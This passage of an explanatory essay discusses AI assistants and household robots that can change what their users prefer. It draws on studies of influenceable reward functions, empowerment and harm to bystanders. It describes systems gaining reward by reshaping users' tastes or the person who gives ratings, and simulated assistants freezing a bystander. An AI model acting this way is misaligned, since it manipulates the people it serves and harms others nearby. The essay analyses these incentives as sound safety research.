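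Their formula does let the value of a goal depend on the user's internal state, such as hunger or tiredness, so a designer could try to accommodate new tastes by counting a love of eggs as part of that state. The robot would then rightly get credit for making eggs for someone who has come to love them. But it would also get credit for creating that love, even if the user would not have wanted the change.

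### Porridge or eggs for 100 mornings

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models situations like this. At each moment, the person is in a "cognitive state", which covers whatever affects how they judge things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. The system's actions can change both this state and the world. A system influences a person's reward function if it makes the function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

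Each reward function can also assign value to what happens while the person has a different one. Someone whose preference changes from porridge to eggs can dread the eggs beforehand and afterward think the months of porridge were a waste. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

They compare eight objectives for such situations. Three of them amount to serving a person's initial, current or final preferences. To see how these differ, suppose the robot will make breakfast for 100 mornings. The user starts out valuing porridge at 1.0 and eggs at 0.8. After 20 mornings of eggs, they value porridge at 0.6 and eggs at 1.2, and their tastes then stay that way. If the robot makes only porridge, their tastes don't change.

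| Preferences that count | Total for porridge every morning | Total for eggs every morning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 100 | 80 | Porridge |
| Current on each morning | 100 | 112 | Eggs |
| Final | 100 | 120 | Eggs |

A robot that serves initial preferences has no incentive to make this user love eggs. But suppose the user comes to love eggs while staying with a friend. The robot would keep making porridge, now worth 0.6 to them, when it could make eggs worth 1.2. A robot that learned its user's habits for two months and then stopped learning would behave much like this. Carroll and colleagues call the problem lock-in, and they warn that retraining may not solve it, because a user the system has kept in one state may express the same preference again.

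A robot that serves users' initial preferences can still influence them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he became one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

If each morning is judged by the user's preferences that morning, eggs lose 0.2 compared with porridge on each of the first 20 mornings, a total of 4, and gain 0.2 on each of the other 80, a total of 16. Making eggs breaks even after 40 mornings. A robot that plans a month ahead makes porridge, and one that plans a year ahead makes eggs to change the user's tastes. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a one-way change. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change,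 a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause it.

Designers could make the robot consider only today's breakfast. It would then make porridge for a porridge lover and eggs for an egg lover, without trying to change what either of them likes. But a short-sighted robot can do harm that a far-sighted one would avoid. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which people click on now but which makes them trust the recommendations less later.

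Serving the user's final preferences favours eggs most strongly, because it also applies the user's later tastes to the 20 mornings on which they would rather have had porridge. Under this objective, changing the user's tastes scores higher by the 20th morning, when eggs total 24 and porridge 20. A robot that learned from a satisfaction rating at the end of each month could have the same incentive, since it could raise its score by changing the person who gives the rating. One argument for final preferences is that people often learn to like things and are glad they did. For example, someone who hated exercise in January may be grateful in June to whoever kept suggesting it.

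These totals assume that an egg lover's 1.2 and a porridge lover's 1.0 are on the same scale. Suppose the changed values are instead 0.3 for porridge and 0.6 for eggs. The user still likes eggs twice as much as porridge and would make the same choices. But the eggs are worth only 64 in total by current preferences and 60 by final ones, so porridge has the higher total under all three objectives. A robot that observes only which breakfast the user picks can't tell these two cases apart.

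### A test that every version of the user must pass

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious objective that doesn't require comparing the two scales. Under this objective, which they call unambiguous desirability, a robot may act only in ways that score at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the courses of action that pass, the designer rules out any for which an alternative scores higher under one reward function and no lower under the others.

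Suppose that without the robot's help, the user would make their own porridge, and that the effort takes 0.1 off the value of each breakfast. If the robot does nothing, each breakfast is worth 0.9 by the user's original tastes and 0.5 by the changed ones. Porridge made by the robot passes because it is worth 1.0 and 0.6. Eggs every morning fail because they are worth only 0.8 by the original tastes, which is less than 0.9, but eggs on up to half the mornings would pass.

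If cooking is harder for the user and lowers the value of a breakfast by 0.3, doing nothing is worth only 0.7 by the user's original tastes, so eggs every morning also pass the test. The more help someone needs, the more the robot can change their tastes and still pass, because almost anything it does is better than no help. The test therefore offers very little protection to users who can't cook at all.

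The test is too strict in other cases, including several of Carroll and colleagues' examples where the only behaviour that passes is doing nothing. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their deliberately simple examples show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real home. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every reward function the person could have and how each arises, so more data about the user wouldn't remove the disagreement.

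A formula that uses only the values in the model can't always give the right answer. Carroll and colleagues describe a man whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, and a tired woman whose AI personal trainer could nudge her off the sofa. Beforehand, neither wants this influence, but both would be glad of it afterwards. The two examples have the same mathematical structure, so any such formula must treat them alike, yet many people would object to the first system and welcome the second.

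### When does a changed preference count?

A designer could separate the two cases by asking whether the person would endorse the change on reflection. The woman on the sofa probably would, and the conspiracy theorist probably wouldn't if he could see how he came by his beliefs. Ideal observer theory is a demanding version of this idea, in which the right evaluation is the one a fully informed, impartial and calm person would make. As Carroll and colleagues point out, no real person meets those conditions, so a designer would have to settle for an approximation.

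Asking the egg lover whether they are glad of the change is a weak test, because the robot has already changed the person answering. The answer would be more informative if they first learned how the change happened. If they found out that the robot had made eggs every morning because eggs were quicker to cook, they might still be glad, or they might feel taken advantage of. Either way, their answer would reflect a judgement about the process as well as a fondness for eggs.

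Another view is that preferences are suspect if people form them because they have few options. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences, and the standard example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Similarly, a person who depends on a robot for breakfast and gets only eggs may come to prefer eggs. But everyone adapts to their circumstances, and it would be insulting to dismiss what disabled people say they want because they have had fewer choices. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that whether the person endorses them on reflection helps to distinguish them from sour grapes.

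The robot could make porridge as easy to get as eggs at breakfast for a few weeks and record what the user asks for. If they keep choosing eggs, lack of choice is unlikely to be the whole reason, although habit might be.

A third position concerns the method of influence more than its result. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" for ways of steering people that don't forbid any option and are easy to avoid. In *Robotic Nudges* (2016), Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin consider whether companion robots should nudge their owners towards more ethical behaviour. They caution that such steering still raises ethical questions, even though designers of other products already steer people. On the more permissive view, steering is acceptable if it is open and easy to refuse. For example, a robot could announce that it will suggest eggs for a month because the user's doctor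 recommended more protein, and stop when told to.

Critics of nudging object that it is paternalistic because someone else decides what is good for the user. Carroll and colleagues raise this worry about the personal trainer, since the woman may have good reason to want to be left alone. Refusing a robot is also harder than it looks. Two participants in the candy experiment thought about sparing the robot arm effort, and people who would ignore a leaflet about protein may feel rude turning down a cooked breakfast. Once a nudge has changed someone's tastes, they no longer want to refuse. An easy way to refuse therefore protects people mainly at the start, before they know how much the nudge will change them.

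These three views can lead to different conclusions about the same preference. A user might endorse a love of eggs that the robot produced in secret, or regret one that it encouraged openly. Openness seems the most useful requirement in practice, because a designer can check whether the robot disclosed what it was doing, while nobody can observe what the user would think under ideal conditions. But disclosure isn't enough for someone who can't remember it, such as the man with dementia whose robot prompts him to exercise.

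### Asking, undoing and holding back

The simplest safeguard is to ask first. *PACT* (2026) describes a system for robots that help the same person over many days. Each time, the system decides whether to ask a question or act. In tests with simulated people, versions that could ask questions were generally better at identifying people's intentions and tasks than versions that couldn't. The effective versions asked only when the robot lacked the information to act reliably, and the benefit did not come from asking more often.

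Asking lets the user decide, but it interrupts them. *PACT* measured how well the robot worked out what people wanted at the time, and a robot can get that right after it has changed what they want. Like the retrained breakfast robot, the robot may also stop asking once the user has settled into eggs. Asking "Shall I make eggs?" may even make the user more likely to choose eggs, because they have to think of an alternative. It might be better to ask whether they would like to go back to porridge for a while, since this lets them know that something has changed.

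Robots can also favor actions that are easy to undo. Patel and Chernova note that a robot's planner should distinguish reversible actions from irreversible or wasteful ones. For example, a robot can put eggs on the counter and leave the user to crack them. This limits the damage from a wrong guess, but it saves the user less work and does less to protect their tastes. If the robot keeps putting out eggs, the user may come to like porridge less, and they can't reverse that change as easily as they can put an egg back in the fridge.

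Periods without help, as in the home experiment and the two-breakfast example described earlier, can provide a baseline for the user's tastes. But a baseline recorded before the robot started helping goes out of date. Later breaks show what the user wants at that point, though if the robot has already given the user a lasting taste for eggs, the user will keep choosing them during the break.

Users who can't safely go without help could still ask for it during a break, but those who dislike giving commands might ask for less than they want.

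Designers who have a baseline can penalise the robot for moving preferences away from it. In the breakfast example, if current preferences count, eggs beat porridge by 12 over 100 mornings, so a one-off penalty of 20 for changing the user's tastes would make porridge the better choice. But over 365 mornings eggs are ahead by 65, and the same penalty is too small. A penalty of more than 0.2 for every morning on which the user's tastes differ from the baseline would make porridge the better choice however far ahead the robot plans.

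Two of Carroll and colleagues' objectives pursue the same aim without a penalty. The first judges each breakfast by the tastes the user would have had that day without the robot. The second lets the robot serve current preferences, but only in ways that leave the user's tastes to develop as they would have without it. Both allow for people changing by themselves, which judging by initial preferences does not. But both give up the chance for a robot to help people change in ways they couldn't manage alone, such as learning to enjoy vegetables. The second, stricter objective would also forbid most useful help if almost all help affects what people like. Under the first, if the robot has already accidentally changed someone's tastes from porridge to eggs, it should still serve them porridge.

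### Keeping the user's options open

A robot might avoid choosing between sets of preferences by helping the user reach whatever they want. *AvE* (2020) describes an assistant that does this by increasing people's ability to affect their surroundings, which researchers call empowerment. The assistant removes obstacles so that people can reach their goals themselves, and it needs no information about what those goals are. Its designers tested it with real users and acknowledge that it can't outperform an assistant that knows the goal.

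*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to more complex settings, including the simulated cooking game Overcooked. It measures empowerment by the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens later, which is roughly how much an observer could learn about the outcome from seeing what the person did.

Suppose a user asks for porridge on half of mornings and eggs on the other half. If the robot always makes what they ask for, the request determines the outcome, and the user has one bit of empowerment, the information in a fair coin toss. If the robot gets one request in ten wrong, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If the robot always makes eggs, the user has no empowerment.

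A robot that maximises this quantity gains a lot by following requests, and gains nothing from a user preferring eggs to porridge as such. But the 2024 method uses "effective empowerment", which depends on what people actually do, while much of the earlier work measured the most they could do. In this example, someone who asks for eggs every morning has zero effective empowerment, even if the robot would make porridge on request, because their request never varies. Someone who asks for eggs nine times out of ten has about 0.47 bits. If the robot can affect what people ask for, it can therefore raise its score by influencing a contented egg lover to alternate between eggs and porridge.

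The 2024 paper proves that maximising effective empowerment guarantees a minimum for the average reward people achieve, provided the robot looks far enough ahead. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that people can reach every possible state and that their wants are spread evenly over those states, so that milk on the floor counts as much as milk in a glass. It also assumes that each person has a fixed reward function, as the 2016 game does, so the guarantee doesn't cover people whose tastes change.

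Empowerment therefore keeps porridge available to the user but doesn't protect the user's liking for it. It can also conflict with anticipation, since a table laid early for dinner is harder to use for anything else. A robot that strongly favors keeping options open may leave the user to do tasks that close them, such as laying the table.

### Whose options?

Other people share the user's surroundings. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves only its user. They ran simulations on a five-by-five grid, where the user and the bystander each walked to a series of goals. Boxes blocked some routes, and the assistant could move the boxes.

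The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. For each kind of assistant, the table shows how many of 100 layouts left the bystander with less empowerment than random actions would have.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
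|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two training methods did not differ significantly when the assistant could move only nearby boxes. With more powerful assistants, training on empowerment was clearly less harmful to the bystander. Assistants that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the goal. Assistants trained on empowerment already accounted for those movements, so they gained less by stopping them.

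The percentages depend on the comparison with an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left it there because moving the box never helped the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by luck, so this counts as disempowerment, although the bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant. It is debatable whether leaving someone stuck is a harm or only a failure to help, but it counts toward the percentages the same way as freezing them. The percentages also don't measure how much empowerment the bystanders lost.

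Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts in which an assistant that empowered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached their goals.

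The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objectively correct weighting. Patel and Chernova similarly write that a robot serving several people in a household must learn what each values and keep some hierarchy of control for when they disagree. A doctor might want the robot to preserve a patient's independence by leaving them some of the cooking, while the patient would rather have breakfast made. Patel and Chernova call arbitration between such values "a genuine ethical problem" and don't propose a rule for it.
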